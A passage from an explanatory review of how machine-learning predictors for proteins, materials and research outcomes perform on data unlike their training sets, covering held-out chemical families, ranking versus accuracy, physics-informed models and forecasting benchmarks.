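Updating a model with new measurements also helps. Zhang and colleagues did this after each round of laboratory tests, and for two enzymes they found variants more than ten times as active as the natural enzyme after testing at most 100 sequences. *Few-shot Protein Fitness Prediction via In-context Learning and Test-time Training* (2025) examines more distant sequences, natural relatives of a protein that differ from it at many sites. With up to 32 measured examples in its input, the model's ranking correlation was only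 0.06 to 0.10. It had to train further on the examples to adapt.

### Holding out whole chemical families

A randomly chosen test set can be far too easy for a materials predictor. *Benchmarking GNNs for OOD Materials Property Prediction with Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) points out that materials databases contain many similar entries, so such a set will include materials much like those in the training data. Researchers therefore often hold out a whole family for testing, such as all compounds containing one element or all molecules with the same core structure.

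Predictors usually make larger errors on new material. *BOOM* (2025) compares more than 150 combinations of model and molecular property. Even the best model's average error was three times as large on unfamiliar molecules as on familiar ones. *Deep learning directed synthesis of fluid ferroelectric materials* (2025) reports laboratory tests that also suggest models developed with random test sets were worse at judging newly designed molecules than they had seemed.

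But holding out a family does not always make a test hard. Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024), in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, ran over 700 such tests. In most of them, the models predicted formation energy, the energy released or absorbed when a compound forms from its elements. The measure of accuracy, R², is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always predicts the average of the test set. The table gives results for ALIGNN, a network that treats a crystal as a graph of atoms and bonds, on one large database:

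| Materials left out of training | R² on those materials |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of the database | 0.996 |
| All crystals in one symmetry group | Above 0.95 in every test |
| All compounds of one element | Above 0.95 in 85% of tests |
| All compounds of any element in row 4, 5 or 6 of the periodic table | 0.95 to 0.97 |
| All crystals resembling a Heusler alloy | 0.86 |

ALIGNN's average error on the Heusler-like crystals was 0.08 electronvolts per atom, more than twice its error of 0.033 on a random test set. Its predictions were still good for a type of structure absent from its training data.

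Li and colleagues explain that many of these tests were easier than they looked because crystals from different symmetry groups can be almost identical. Stretching a cubic crystal slightly puts it in another group, so removing every cubic crystal from the training data still leaves many that are nearly cubic.

The models can handle new elements because of how they describe atoms. ALIGNN receives properties such as an element's electronegativity (how strongly it attracts electrons) and its position in the periodic table. An element missing from the training data then lies between its neighbours, so the model can interpolate. Li and colleagues showed this with about 1,200 structures made from six neighbouring metals, chromium to copper. When they left out one metal at a time, even a simple model based on decision trees reached an R² between 0.87 and 0.93, compared with 0.93 on a random test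 set.

A comparison of training and test materials using such descriptions showed that most of the supposedly distant test sets lay in regions that the training data covered well. The test sets with poor results lay mostly outside those regions. For these, adding training data or training for longer made little difference and sometimes made the predictions worse.

The same test can therefore be close to the training data for one model and far from it for another. Li and colleagues also tested a language model that reads a written description of each crystal. It treats an element's name as just another word, so nothing in its input shows that an unfamiliar element resembles familiar ones. The model did well on random tests and on new crystal structures but was the worst model in most tests with new elements.

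Counting mutations is a similarly rough measure of distance for proteins. Gelman and colleagues tested 20 designs from a green fluorescent protein model trained on 64 examples. All ten designs that used only mutations found in those examples fluoresced, including the five with ten mutations each. Of the ten designs that used only mutations absent from the examples, four of the five with five mutations fluoresced, as did two of the five with ten. Designs with ten familiar mutations therefore fluoresced more often than designs with five new ones, although these samples are tiny.

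### When the ranking survives

A predictor can get every value wrong and still put candidates in the right order. Suppose three materials have energies of −3, −2 and −1, and a model predicts −1, 0 and 1. The order is correct, but every prediction is too high by 2 and R² is −5. Subtracting 2 from each prediction would correct them all.

Something similar happened in Li and colleagues' hardest tests, where the missing element was hydrogen, fluorine or oxygen. R² was poor for all three, and below zero for hydrogen and fluorine. But ALIGNN's predictions still had a correlation of 0.7 with the true energies for hydrogen compounds and 0.9 for oxygen compounds. The predictions were mostly too high, and Li and colleagues note that a simple linear correction can remove such a bias.

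Someone could therefore still use the ranking to choose among hydrogen compounds, but not to compare them with other materials. Lower formation energies usually mean more stable compounds, so the model would rank the hydrogen compounds too low. To correct this, the developer would need the true energies of at least a few hydrogen compounds.

A model that ranks candidates well overall can also miss the best ones. Gelman and colleagues found that protein models with high ranking correlations were not always good at finding the top 100 variants. In another test, they trained models only on variants that worked less well than the natural protein, then tested how well the models ranked the better ones. For most datasets, every model's correlation was below 0.3. They suggest this is because the ways to break a protein differ from the ways to improve it. A model trained on the worse variants can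 learn which mutations to avoid without learning which ones would help.

Fahlberg and colleagues' models had lower ranking correlations for three and four mutations than for one or two, but the correlations stayed above zero. In the rubisco study, the ranking of combinations was worse than random. Rescaling would not have corrected it, because the errors affected only some combinations.

### What physical knowledge adds

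Physical calculations can provide information about parts of a protein that the training data leave out. Barethiya, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming extrapolation challenges of deep learning by incorporating physics*, gave their models estimates of how each mutation changes the energy of the folded protein, and of how much each site moves. They then compared three kinds of test for five proteins. The table gives the correlation between predicted and measured function for a convolutional network:

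| Protein | Random test | New mutations at known sites | New sites | New sites, with physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB1 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.43 |
| Pab1 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.17 | 0.48 |
| Green fluorescent protein | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| Ube4b | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Bgl3 | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.31 |

Adding physics made little difference on random tests. At new sites, it greatly improved the network's predictions, which were otherwise almost useless, but they were still far less accurate than on random tests. Adding scores from a model of protein evolution raised the values in the last column to between 0.40 and 0.69 for Pab1, Ube4b and Bgl3, and slightly lowered them for the other two proteins.

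The same physical information did not help linear regression, whose correlation at new sites never rose above 0.10. Linear regression has separate weights for each site, so it cannot learn the weights for a site that is never mutated in the training data. A convolutional network uses the same weights at every site, so it can learn what an energy change means at one site and apply this at another. Linear regression did well in the GB1 design study because its training data covered nearly all single mutations.

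Gelman and colleagues trained networks first on simulated physics and then on laboratory measurements. In one comparison, about 29 extra simulated variants improved the predictions as much as one extra measurement. But training on simulations does not guarantee accurate predictions for new structures. When they trained a general network on simulations of 148 proteins, its predictions correlated with the simulated energy at 0.85 for structures included in training but only 0.16 for others. The networks that helped most were trained on simulations of the same protein they were later used to evaluate.

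Results in chemistry are similarly mixed. *BOOM* reports that models with strong built-in assumptions can do well on unfamiliar molecules when the property is simple, but that large general-purpose chemistry models did not extrapolate strongly. *Benchmarking bandgap prediction in semiconductors under experimental and realistic evaluation settings* (2026) holds out one family of semiconductors at a time. Nearly every model had unusually large errors for silicides and antimonides, and pretraining sometimes made these errors larger.

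### Forecasting the results of research

Language models can also predict an experiment's outcome from a written description. The main danger in testing these predictions is leakage. If the result was in the training data, the model may be reproducing it rather than predicting it. Researchers usually guard against this by testing on results published after the model's training cutoff.

*SciPredict* (2026) tests whether models can predict the results of natural science experiments, using papers published after March 2025 and no web search. Some models were slightly more accurate than human experts in the relevant field, but still far from accurate enough to guide experiments without supervision. The experts were clearly better calibrated, meaning that their confidence matched how often they were right. An expert's doubt is therefore a useful sign that an experiment is worth running, which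 a poorly calibrated model does not provide.

Once models have trained on papers from after March 2025, these questions will no longer test whether they can predict unseen results. Recent results also aren't necessarily different in kind from the training data, because many new papers apply known methods to known problems. A model may predict those results by interpolation, as ALIGNN could for a missing metal.

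Other studies measure ranking rather than absolute accuracy, by testing whether a system can predict which of two research ideas will do better on a standard test. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) describes a system that combines paper search with a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on 6,000 pairs of past ideas. In each of its 1,585 test pairs, at least one idea appeared after the model's training data ended in June 2024. The other idea could be older, so a model might do well by favouring whichever looks newer. The researchers therefore checked for superficial shortcuts with three tests of their own and hundreds proposed by language models, and report that the system was robust.

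They also recruited researchers to run experiments on 35 more ideas. This is a better safeguard than a date limit, because nobody knows the results of an experiment before it is run.

Training on past results seems to matter more than the size of the model. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) uses 11,488 pairs of ideas from 724 public leaderboards, which rank methods by their scores on a shared test. After fine-tuning, models with only 8 billion parameters made better forecasts than the leading general models. Some of this skill carried over to tests outside language processing and to pairs that other researchers had collected, but most of it could still be specific to that field.

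*Edustories* (2026) asked experts and language models to predict how real classroom interventions had turned out, though forecasts of human behaviour are harder to compare with physical experiments. The experts were right between 57.3% and 64.2% of the time, and the models between 45.7% and 58.0%. The experts often predicted a short-term success where the intervention had failed, while the models had trouble telling short-term from lasting success. Because their mistakes differed, people and models might do better together than either would alone.

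Evaluators are hardest to test on unconventional ideas. Leaderboards and published papers contain only ideas that someone thought worth trying and reporting, so high accuracy on them is weak evidence of accuracy on ideas that most researchers would have rejected. The citation-predicting evaluator described at the start has a further problem, because researchers may be slow to cite a correct idea that few of them accept. To find out whether a model can recognise good unconventional ideas, someone would have to run experiments on a sample of ideas that both the model and most experts expect to fail.
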